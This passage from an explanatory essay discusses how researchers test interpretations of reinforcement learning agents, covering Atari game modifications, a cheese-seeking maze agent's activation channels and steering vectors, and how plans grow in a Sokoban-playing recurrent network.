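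It is usually enough to make one change per episode, before the agent's first step, and to clear the agent's memory between episodes. To test an interpretation of what the agent remembers, the researcher has to make the change midway through the episode, and should include control episodes with a similar interruption that leaves everything where it was.

### One hand-picked level

If Atrey and colleagues had only shifted the Breakout bricks to the right, the tunnel would have remained salient and the claim about aiming would have looked stronger. Results can also depend on details that seem unimportant to the builder. HackAtari has one version of Freeway that stops all the cars and another, labelled "stop all cars edge", that appears to stop them at the edge of the screen. Blüml and colleagues report these scores, with the unaltered game for comparison:

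| Version of Freeway | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 33 |
| All cars stopped | 8 | 35 |
| All cars stopped, edge version | 39 | 11 |

Someone who had built only the edge version would have concluded that PPO agents cope with stationary cars and IMPALA agents don't. With the other version, they would have concluded the opposite.

The size of a change matters too. In Space Invaders, the player can hide from enemy fire behind shields. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields by one pixel, agents trained with an algorithm called i-DQN scored 3,853, compared with 3,225 in the original game, a difference well within the noise. When the shields were moved by three pixels, the score dropped to 1,037.

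A researcher should therefore write a rule for generating levels, such as "the cross in any open square at least four steps from the corner", and draw many levels from it at random. This also prevents the builder from keeping only the level that worked. If the result holds in only some levels, the pattern of exceptions may suggest a rival explanation that nobody had considered.

### One training run

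Two agents that learned by the same procedure can differ because training starts from random weights and involves random exploration. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters when the environment changes. For each of eight algorithms and three Toybox games, they trained 11 agents that differed only in these random factors. They took 30 game states from one agent's play and made dozens of changes to each, such as removing an enemy or shifting the shields. They then compared the actions the other ten agents chose in each original and altered state.

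Their measure of agreement, $R$, is easiest to follow for agents that always choose their preferred action. If $p_a$ is the share of the $N$ agents that choose action $a$, then

$$R = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a}{\log_2 N}$$

When all ten agents choose the same action, the sum is 0 and $R$ is 1. When five go left and five go right, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is about 3.32, so $R$ is about 0.70. An even spread over four actions gives about 0.40.

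After 10 million frames of training on Space Invaders, DQN agents had an average agreement $R$ of 0.465 in the original states and 0.358 in the altered ones. This is a lot of disagreement, but much of it was already present in the original states, which the team could tell only because they had included those states. The changes didn't always increase disagreement, and in Amidar, DQN's agreement rose from 0.332 to 0.582.

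Neither high scores nor agreement guaranteed the other. After only 50,000 frames, the DQN agents agreed almost perfectly because they were all repeating the same default action.

These figures probably overstate how much agents differ in what they pursue. Two agents may both be heading for the cross but take different first steps, which seems quite likely in a maze with several equally short routes. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that agents might share a strategy while differing in individual actions, but they think this implausible. When an algorithm's policy chooses at random among several actions, the measure also counts that randomness as disagreement, so even identical agents would score below 1.

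How many training runs a researcher needs depends on the claim. "This network follows the opponent's paddle" can be tested on that network alone. But "PPO agents follow the opponent's paddle in Pong" is a claim about a training procedure, so a thousand games with one agent count as a single example. Most of the HackAtari experiments used three training runs, which is not many. If only 60% of runs produced the behaviour, all three would still show it about 22% of the time. With ten runs, the chance that all of them would show it falls to 0.6%.

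### A checklist for building a test

1. State the measure of success before the first run, including the result that would count against the account. Choose something close to the claim, such as which paddle the agent's own paddle follows, and not just the score.
2. Change the game's state where possible, and compare the state before and after to confirm that the intended change happened and nothing else did.
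3. Build a matched control change, about as unusual as the real one, for which every account predicts the same behaviour.
4. Check that the altered game is playable, by training a new agent on it or by starting the original agent closer to the thing it is supposed to pursue.
5. Draw several levels from a written rule, with one change per episode and the agent's memory cleared in between.
6. Use several training seeds if the claim is about a training procedure, and report each agent's result separately.

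## What did internal edits and moved cheese show about a maze-solving agent?

Researchers tested one maze-solving network both by editing its internals and by moving the object it had learned to find, so the two kinds of test can be compared directly. Moving the object exposed a gap that the edits had left.

### The agent and a public forecast

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. For one, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner and ignore cheese anywhere else. For the others, the cheese was at a random place within a larger region at the top right. Going to the corner isn't enough to succeed in those mazes, but the agents still used location as a substitute for the cheese unless their region was quite large.

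Mini and colleagues picked the agent that had been trained with the cheese always in the top right 5×5 squares. Its network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. The agent starts at the bottom left, and at each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves one square or stays put. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. By the end of training, the agent reliably reached the cheese.

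Before the team published its results, project supervisor Alex Turner (username TurnTrout) asked readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Shard theory is the view that training leaves an agent with several goals, each active in particular situations. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions along the way to guard against hindsight bias. Turner asked readers which features of a maze would decide whether the agent went for the cheese, and whether editing a few activations could redirect it.

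One reader wondered whether the team had also written down what it expected if a given assumption held and if it failed, since a wrong prediction is otherwise easy to explain away. The criticism is fair, because most of the questions were about what the team would find, and few linked a finding to one account of the agent over another.

### Cheese or corner at a fork

If the cheese lies on the way to the top right corner, the agent's route doesn't reveal which of the two it is pursuing. The useful mazes have a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in its old 5×5 region. They recorded one run in each of the remaining 5,239.

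The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Otherwise it usually headed for the top right, though in some mazes it reached neither. To find out what made the difference, the team tried eleven features of the maze and kept three:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

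They combined these by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

Here $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the three distances. Their weights were all negative, so the agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the distances was larger. On mazes not used in the fitting, the formula predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the formula removes a bit over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities and could choose differently in a second run.

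Leaving out one feature at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Features in the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner mostly determines whether the agent goes to the cheese. In their earlier forum post, Mini and colleagues describe one maze where the agent makes a four-square detour for the cheese and another, with the cheese further from the corner, where it won't make a two-square detour.

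The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most interesting feature, but it has the weakest evidence. The agent sees the whole maze at once, so an agent that weighed its reward against the time needed to get it should respond only to the number of steps. Turner had proposed testing for an effect of straight-line distance before the project began, and the team had predicted one from shard theory. But the two distances to the cheese usually rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and the straight-line distance adds only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The team also ran the regression on 13 agents whose training regions ranged from 3×3 to 15×15. The other two features had negative weights for all 13 agents. The straight-line distance had a negative weight for nine, zero for three and a positive weight for one.

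Changing the maze would test this better than more regression. The team did something similar for the number of steps, comparing two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer walk to the cheese in one. The agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk was longer. To test straight-line distance, another pair of mazes would keep the number of steps the same but fold the corridor in one so that the cheese was closer in a straight line.

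One reader predicted these effects fairly well, giving the three features credences of 90%, 73% and 70%, in the order listed above. But the same reader gave credences between 80% and 92% to three other measures of how close the cheese was to the corner, and none of those had a stable effect once the regression included the other variables.

### One goal, two goals or a rule with conditions

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Neither "it goes to the cheese" nor "it goes to the corner" accounts for its behaviour across these mazes. In the discussion of the forum post, Turner pointed out that going to the corner would not have earned full reward in training, because the cheese could be in any open square of the 5×5 region. He took this as evidence against the idea that training selects a single goal that maximises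 reward. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such a strong version of that idea, since it would also predict agents that memorise their training data.

The regression shows that the agent's choice depends on distances in a way that people can partly predict. This is a slightly weaker claim than that the agent has several goals. An agent that switches between a cheese goal and a corner goal would behave this way, but so would an agent with one rule, such as "head for the top right, and turn off for any cheese that comes close enough". Both accounts lead to the same predictions in these mazes. The team itself warned that "cheese plus corner" was too tidy, because it had at first dismissed the runs that ended elsewhere as exceptions.

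A sceptical commenter thought that slightly better training would produce an agent that always went for the cheese, so the pattern was a symptom of a half-trained network. Turner disagreed and predicted that the pattern would persist through many small changes to training. The network had learned its training task well, so it wasn't half-trained in the ordinary sense, but the study didn't include retraining to test either prediction.

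### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55, one of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, had positive activations where the cheese was and negative ones elsewhere. Setting the channel to zero made the agent slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese and had no other visible effect. The team then moved the cheese around, watched the activations, and found eleven channels that tracked its position.

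They then tested the idea that these channels influence the agent only by encoding the cheese's position. If so, resampling the eleven channels (replacing their activations with those from another maze) should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, the agent should act as though its own cheese had moved there.

In 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% is consistent with this account, because the new position may lie down the same branch as the old one, or the agent may have been ignoring the cheese anyway. The 11% is more of a problem, because under this account it should have been zero.

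Another measure gives a less flattering picture. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese matters for the cheese channels and not for the others, as the team expected. But 0.88 is about 70% of 1.26, so most of the change happened even when the cheese hadn't moved. Turner found this result weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team suggested that the channels it had picked have a large influence in general, and that the average hides a few important changes because it includes many squares where the agent has nothing to decide. Both suggestions are plausible,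 but the channels still seem to carry mostly the cheese's position and some other information.

### Steering with one activation, and with real cheese

If channel 55 carries the cheese's position to the later layers, writing a false position into the channel should steer the agent. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel, corresponding to a square in the maze, to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the false position too, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Steering worked best near the route from the start to the top right corner.

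To measure this, they took the shortest path from the start to a target square and multiplied the probabilities of the $n$ moves along it. They then took the $n$th root, so that long paths didn't score worse merely for being long:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \sqrt[n]{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n}$$

For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the product is 0.288 and the path probability is its cube root, 0.66. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average path probability of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing one activation in each of the eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0, gave 0.695.

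The 0.647 figure is the probability of making the right move at a single step, not the chance of arriving. An agent with that probability at each of ten steps makes all ten moves without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, although it can still arrive after a wrong move by coming back. At 0.695, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is 2.6%, about twice as high, so the difference between the two edits is larger than it first appears.

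For comparison, the team put real cheese on each target square, ran the unmodified network and calculated the same path probabilities. Real cheese drew the agent to the target better than any of the edits did. The difference should have been small if the eleven channels were the only route by which cheese influences the agent and the edits had used them fully. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese, which they hadn't found. Like the invisible buzzsaws in CoinRun, the moved cheese showed how large the effect of a complete edit would have been.

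The shortfall may also be due to the crudeness of the edits. Real cheese produces a pattern of activations in each channel, which a single large number imitates poorly. A fairer comparison would copy all eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square and then calculate the path probability. If real cheese still produced a higher probability, the missing influence would have to come from outside the eleven channels.

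The public forecasts about editing are harder to score than those about behaviour. Five readers gave between 1% and 40% to the claim that hand-editing at most 0.01% of the activations could easily send the agent to a range of places in at least three quarters of mazes. The team edited a single activation, well under 0.01% of its layer, but didn't report success in those terms. Another reader was 75% confident that no edit to under a tenth of the activations would bring the agent to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. Asked for the figures, Turner guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said he hadn't calculated them. He had promised a later post with the team's own answers, but the results post left some of the questions unanswered. Turner also admitted that, in his excitement, he forgot to write down a prediction before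 trying the most striking edit, steering by channel 55.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team had found another way to change the agent's behaviour before finding channel 55. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the activations without cheese from the activations with it. In a toy network with two activations, if these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the difference is (1, 1). In the real network, this "cheese vector" has 32,768 numbers.

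Subtracting the vector while the agent stands at the start of the same maze must restore the activations for a maze without cheese, so testing it only there would be uninformative. But the team calculated the vector once, at the start, and then subtracted it at every square the agent visited. At later squares, the subtraction isn't guaranteed to restore the activations for a maze without cheese. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

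Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. If the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only repeat what the network had already detected.

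If this explanation is right, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The vector did work in other mazes, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The edited agent should also behave like an unedited agent in the same maze with the cheese removed. When the team compared the two, their behaviour matched at every square in several mazes but differed in a few, so "it hides the cheese" is a good but incomplete approximation.

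The team made a second vector, for the top right corner, by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get further up into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away. The first vector had shown the opposite pattern. Hiding and repeating explain this result less neatly, and the team had no full explanation.

### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a goal?

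Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the forum post asked why it wasn't the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Such a belief should change when the cheese moves. Similarly, a person who hears that a café has moved across the street will cross the street to reach it, but still wants the same thing.

Grietzer replied that the cheese channels seem to trigger different computations, each encouraging the agent to go for the cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, could steer the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that normally contains the cheese, and that any motivation has to consist of simple operations that don't individually look like motivation. The commenter accepted this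 but saw a practical difference, because in a more capable agent with complicated plans, changing a belief won't reliably produce the desired behaviour, whereas changing what the agent values might. Turner agreed that redirecting an advanced system by changing its beliefs probably wasn't practical.

The commenter was probably right about channel 55. Each convolutional layer spreads information only a short distance, so activations at this depth depend mainly on the nearby part of the picture. In a large maze, the activation at the cheese's position therefore can't reflect whether the agent will choose the cheese at a fork on the far side. The resampling results also support the commenter, because activations from another maze with the cheese in the same place seldom changed the agent's decision, even though the agent must have ignored the cheese in some of those mazes.

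Two proposed changes to the maze, neither of them part of the study, could help show where in the network a position turns into a target. The first is to put two pieces of cheese in opposite directions from the decision square. A channel that records where cheese is should then have two bright spots wherever the agent goes, while a channel that records the target should have one, at the piece the agent walks to. The second is to leave the cheese in place and change only the walls, so that the agent goes for the cheese in one maze and for the corner in the other. A record of the cheese's position should stay the same, while a record of the target should change.

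Channel 55 would presumably behave like a record of position in both tests. The researcher would learn more by checking each later layer in turn to find the first whose activations follow the agent's choice. Another commenter had a similar idea about the cheese vector. Removing the cheese from the pixels trivially produces an agent that can't see it, so the layer where subtracting the vector stops having this effect may be where the network has begun to plan its moves.

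### Where the wrong turn comes from

A later project on the same network started instead with the last convolutional layer. The researcher built two mazes that differed in one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for activations that changed. Several channels encoded a direction to move in. The agent went up when the activations in channel 121 had a high sum, and right when those in channel 73 did.

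The researcher then took mazes in which the agent stood at a decision square and channel 73 had a high total:

| What happened | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went right, towards the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| The agent went right, towards the corner | 0% | 65% |
| The agent went another way | 2% | 2% |

The agent obeyed the signal just as faithfully in both kinds of maze. What changed was the signal, which was a reliable guide to the cheese in the training region and usually pointed to the corner outside it. So the mistake seems to arise before the final layers, which go on treating a high total as a reason to go right. (In the unfamiliar mazes the decision square also tended to be further from the cheese, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.)

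This account led to the prediction that disabling the "up" channel, channel 121, should help the agent when the cheese is in the bottom right corner, because the agent seldom needs to go up in those mazes. In 1,000 such mazes, the original agent reached the cheese about 40% of the time, and the agent with channel 121 set to zero reached it about 52% of the time. This improvement is stronger evidence than a drop in performance would be, because random damage rarely makes a network better at something. It shows that channel 121 pushes the agent upwards, but not whether the push comes from a goal of reaching the top right corner or from a habit of going up.

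### An agent with several targets

Another follow-up suggests that having a dedicated set of channels for a goal was peculiar to an agent with only one object to find. It used the game Heist, where the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers.

The researcher removed all the locks and put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze, so the agent could have walked straight to the gem. It went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Since it didn't need a key, this result counts against the interpretation that ordinary games suggest, which is that the agent collects keys in order to reach the gem.

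The researcher showed the network the same scene with a different object at the end of a corridor each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but with different activation levels, so there was no separate channel for the blue key or the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it still found its way around. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first, but only 52% of the time.

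The researcher proposes spatial gating as the explanation: strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and when it collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. Adding a constant everywhere would then make the early game look like a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. This fits the switch to the green key but doesn't really explain why subtracting leads to the red one, which the researcher is also unsure about. Such large shifts also may not work through the process that the network normally uses to choose a target.

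Setting activations to zero in chosen regions is a gentler edit, because zero is within the activations' normal range. When the researcher did this in three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although the others were open. After the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, no matter which objects were there, so these activations appear to mark places to visit rather than particular keys.

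## Why did a Sokoban agent take the longer of two paths?

The study of the maze agent found channels that track the cheese, but did not explain how the network turns a position into a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains this in some detail for an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. If the explanation is right, the agent takes short paths only because of how its plans grow, and it should take a longer path if that one gets a head start.

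### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent trained on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. It loses 0.1 points for each step and gains 1 for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level.

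Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), using a design from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that nobody gave the agent the rules of the game or a procedure for looking ahead. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. It has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and it runs through all of them three times before every move. Its filters are three squares wide, so each pass through a layer mostly moves information by one square.

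The trained network solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. Its success rate on the harder set rises to 81.3% if the researchers first show it the opening picture for six extra "thinking steps" and ignore its moves during them. The agent also seems to give itself thinking steps. Early in a level, it often walks in a small circle, which reduces its reward and leaves the board unchanged.

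If the agent circles to gain time, freezing the game while it thinks should make the circles unnecessary. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. They also replaced individual circles with frozen steps, one for each step of the circle. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original course for 30 steps or more.

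### How a plan grows

The 2025 account describes where the plan is and how it forms. Of the 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", most of which each represent a single direction. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Other path channels represent the agent's own moves in the same way, or combine several directions. Of the remaining 37 channels, 16 mark the next move or the positions of objects, and the team could not label the other 21.

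Filters that take the picture as input start a plan by raising the activation beside each box and target. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, then copy the activation one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Some of these kernels make the plan turn by copying activation from one direction's channel to another's. They have smaller weights than the kernels that extend the plan in a straight line, so the plan goes straight when it can.

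Walls put negative values into the path channels. The kernels that extend a plan also carry these negative values back along it. This erases the end of a blocked path and lets a side branch grow instead. When two directions compete for the same square, each lowers the other's activation and the stronger one stays active, which the team calls winner-takes-all.

Some channels for moves further in the future (roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead) do not take part in this competition. They are necessary when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The agent's own channels then copy the box's route, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand. A last group of channels picks out the next move.

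Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a straight kernel passes on 0.9 of the activation and a turning kernel passes on 0.5. A plan that starts at 1 and runs straight for five squares ends with a strength of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If one of the five extensions is a turn, the plan ends with $0.9^4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$, so the straight plan wins where the two compete for a square.

### Evidence from inside the network

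To test the division between path channels and other channels, the team erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel's activations from a single observation. This removes any information the channel was carrying over many steps, but keeps its activations closer to their normal range than setting them to zero would.

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate |
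|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The last two rows compare equal numbers of channels, so the number removed doesn't explain the larger drop. But the 10.5% is well above zero, and the experiment doesn't show whether those channels store part of the plan or serve some other necessary function.

Since ablation doesn't show what the channels represent, the team also tested their labels by editing them to make the agent do something other than what it was about to do, at 10,000 moments of play:

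| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The 99.7% is the highest figure but the least informative about planning, because those channels come immediately before the network's output, so the 86.3% for box paths matters more. The agent paths score lower because they influence the agent only when it isn't pushing a box, and the score also includes moments when it is.

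The scoring is also rather generous, since an edit succeeds if it can produce any one of the alternative actions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar edit. It succeeded 82.5% of the time when they counted any alternative direction that didn't obviously trap the box, but 49.3% on average.

Two further edits tested how plans change. In a 20×20 level, a plan growing backwards from the target hit a wall, retreated and took another route. When the team made the negative values near that wall positive, the plan continued through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade beside a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The team thinks the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions.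 In another level, with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between "box down" and "box right" left both routes active.

These results come from one network, but four more training runs produced similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition.

### Steering a similar agent onto the long route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained agent of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a fact from activations. For each square, the probes read whether the agent would step onto it, and from which side, or push a box off it, and in which direction. Each possible answer corresponds to a list of 32 numbers, and adding that list to a square's activations makes the network more likely to represent that answer there.

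The researchers built 25 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 where it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated these to get 200 levels of each kind. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the answer "never" to the squares of the short route. Until the agent had set off along the long route, they also added the appropriate direction at the start of that route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

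| Layer edited | Agent's walk | Agent's walk, random numbers | Box's route | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes clearly did better than random numbers of similar size, though the random numbers still worked surprisingly often. Success rates for the random numbers varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it. Leaving out the "never" edits lowered the success rate, much more for walks than for boxes.

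Bush and colleagues also decoded plans at successive moments and saw them grow from both boxes and targets. This seems to be harder to discover than the plans themselves. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans. Without web access, the teams recovered an average of 75.8% of 11 findings from the original study. They did best at showing that the agent represents future moves and less well at editing those representations, and they did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

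### Why a head start should matter

In an ordinary level, all plans start to grow at the same time and at about the same speed. If a plan grows by one square at each end per round, a route of 7 squares is complete after 4 rounds and a route of 13 squares after 7. Before the longer plan is complete, the shorter one has taken over the box's square and suppressed it. The agent therefore takes the shorter route, although no part of the network compares the two lengths.

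A rival explanation is that the agent takes the shorter route because it incurs a smaller penalty. Each push reduces the reward by 0.1, so training rewarded the agent for avoiding the 0.6 penalty of six extra pushes. Both explanations predict the short route in ordinary levels. They also both predict the long route after the edits by Bush and colleagues, because an agent that compares lengths would still take the long route if its hidden state ruled out the short one.

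The explanations lead to different predictions when both routes are available but one plan is closer to completion. If the network keeps whichever plan connects first, its choice should depend on how many squares each plan is still missing, not on total length. If it compares route lengths, it should take the shorter, 7-square route regardless of which plan is closer to completion.

### The test

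Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by a 13-square path on the left or a 7-square path on the right. They wrote both paths into the network's starting hidden state, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both, and the longer path then suppressed the shorter one. When they left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the shorter path won.

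The comparison between these two runs is the strongest evidence. Each path was the same length in both runs, so a single missing square can explain why the agent's choice changed, but length can't. This counts against the explanation that the agent simply picks the shorter path.

The first run is harder to interpret. With two squares missing from each path, "the first to connect wins" predicts a tie. The team explains the result by strength, since the longer path reached the target by straight extension and therefore arrived with a higher activation. That fits the account, but the team also reports that the competition between directions has built-in biases, such as favouring down over right, so the network may just favour left in a tie. Mirroring the level would help to separate these explanations, because a bias towards left would then favour the shorter path, while straight extension would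 still favour the longer one. It would also help to avoid the tie by leaving one square missing from the longer path and three from the shorter.

The paper describes only this one level and gives no success rate. A single hand-built level can mislead, as the two versions of Freeway did. The risk is greater with this agent because, the team reports, moving it by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for no reason they can identify.

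### Neither an ablation nor a pure environment change

The test left the functions $M$ and $A$ in the earlier causal model unchanged, so every weight stayed the same. But it set the starting value of the memory $m$, which no change to the world can do directly. The test therefore combined a custom-built environment with an internal edit.

A hybrid lets the researcher choose a head start to the exact square, but the network might never reach such a state by itself. Two nearly finished plans for the same box, each missing the same number of squares, are probably rare in play, so the result may depend on how the network handles an unusual memory.

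The longer-path test needs to be run on more than one level, because an agent doesn't always keep to an imposed plan. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's hidden state to force the first four pushes along a roundabout route in a nearly empty level. When they stopped editing, the agent found and took a shorter route. They report that this usually happens with inferior plans. The two results are compatible, because the earlier edits changed only the square where the box currently was, and the rest of the hidden state could still hold the better plan. In the longer-path test, the edits covered almost all of both routes.

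### Changing only the level

Some experiments that Bush and colleagues designed to study replanning come close to a pure version. The researchers started the agent in levels where a wall blocked the best route for a box, then removed the wall after one, two or three steps. The longer route therefore had a head start produced by the network itself.

The agent switched its plan to the new, shorter route in three of the five examples and kept the longer one in the other two. It switched in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step and in one of the two where it disappeared after the second. It did not switch in the level where the wall disappeared after the third. Five hand-built examples are very few, but this is what one would expect if a finished plan suppresses newer ones, and the researchers suspected that the agent treats some routes as complete.

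The agent may also have failed to notice that the wall was gone, since walls never vanish in training. It can at least respond to some changes in the walls, because it replanned in all five examples where the researchers added a wall across its planned route. A larger study could use many levels and remove the wall at each step from the first to the tenth in separate runs. If the account is right, the agent will keep the longer route more often when the wall disappears later.

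Another of their experiments tested how fast plans grow. Each level had a box and target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box onto its target blocks the corridor for good, so the agent has to take the far end into account before its first push. If plans grow square by square, longer corridors should require more thinking time. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to solve at least half of those with 10-square corridors, and three for 14-square corridors.

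The longer-path test could also be run by changing only the environment, without editing the agent's hidden state, though neither team did this. Plans extend more weakly around corners than along straight lines, so the agent might choose a long route with few corners over a shorter one with many, even if both plans start at the same time.

The level would need careful design, because corners also add steps. After pushing a box right, the agent stands to its left and needs at least two more steps to get above the box and push it down. At two steps per corner, a route with 8 pushes and 4 corners takes 16 steps, and a straighter route with 2 corners takes longer only if it has more than 12 pushes. If the researcher counted squares alone, the supposedly longer route might take fewer steps, and both accounts would predict that the agent chooses it.

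It may be easier to test the agent's own walk, because turning a corner takes no extra moves. The agent's path channels also have straight extension kernels, though the researcher would first have to check that they handle corners in the same way. The researcher could then build a series of levels with two corridors, a winding one of fixed length and a straighter one that gets longer from level to level. An agent that compares lengths should switch to the winding corridor as soon as the straighter one is longer. If the choice instead depends on how the path grows in the channels, the agent should switch later, at a length the researcher can estimate from the kernels and record beforehand.

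### Plans that fade in large levels

The account also helps to explain why the agent fails on large boards. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to take boxes through a series of long lanes. The solution is obvious to a person, and the agent finds it on boards up to 15×15. From 16×16 upwards it always fails, however many thinking steps it gets, so lack of time isn't the problem. (The original output layer only accepts 10×10 boards. The team replaced it with a much smaller one that chose the same move about 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels, so these tests don't use quite the original agent.)

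The 2025 analysis found that activations fade as a plan gets longer. If each square multiplied the activation by 0.9, an invented figure, a plan would have 35% of its strength after 10 squares but only 4% after 30. The network trained on small boards, where this fading hardly matters.

If fading causes the failures, strengthening the recurrent kernels, which update and maintain the hidden state, should help. When the team multiplied these kernels by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the blocked path. The original network could solve that level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. This is an internal edit, but it improves performance, as disabling the maze agent's "up" channel did. The repair tests the explanation because the team derived it from the explanation, whereas they already knew about the failures before they had one.

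Larger factors can make the network unstable. In the invented example, a factor of 1.2 changes 0.9 to 1.08, which stops the fading, while 1.4 changes it to 1.26, so that even a bad plan keeps getting stronger until something limits it. The paper's appendix shows the real network stuck in a loop at 1.4, unable to abandon a wrong path. (The main text credits 1.4 with solving a 40×40 level. The appendix credits 1.2, which is probably the right figure.)

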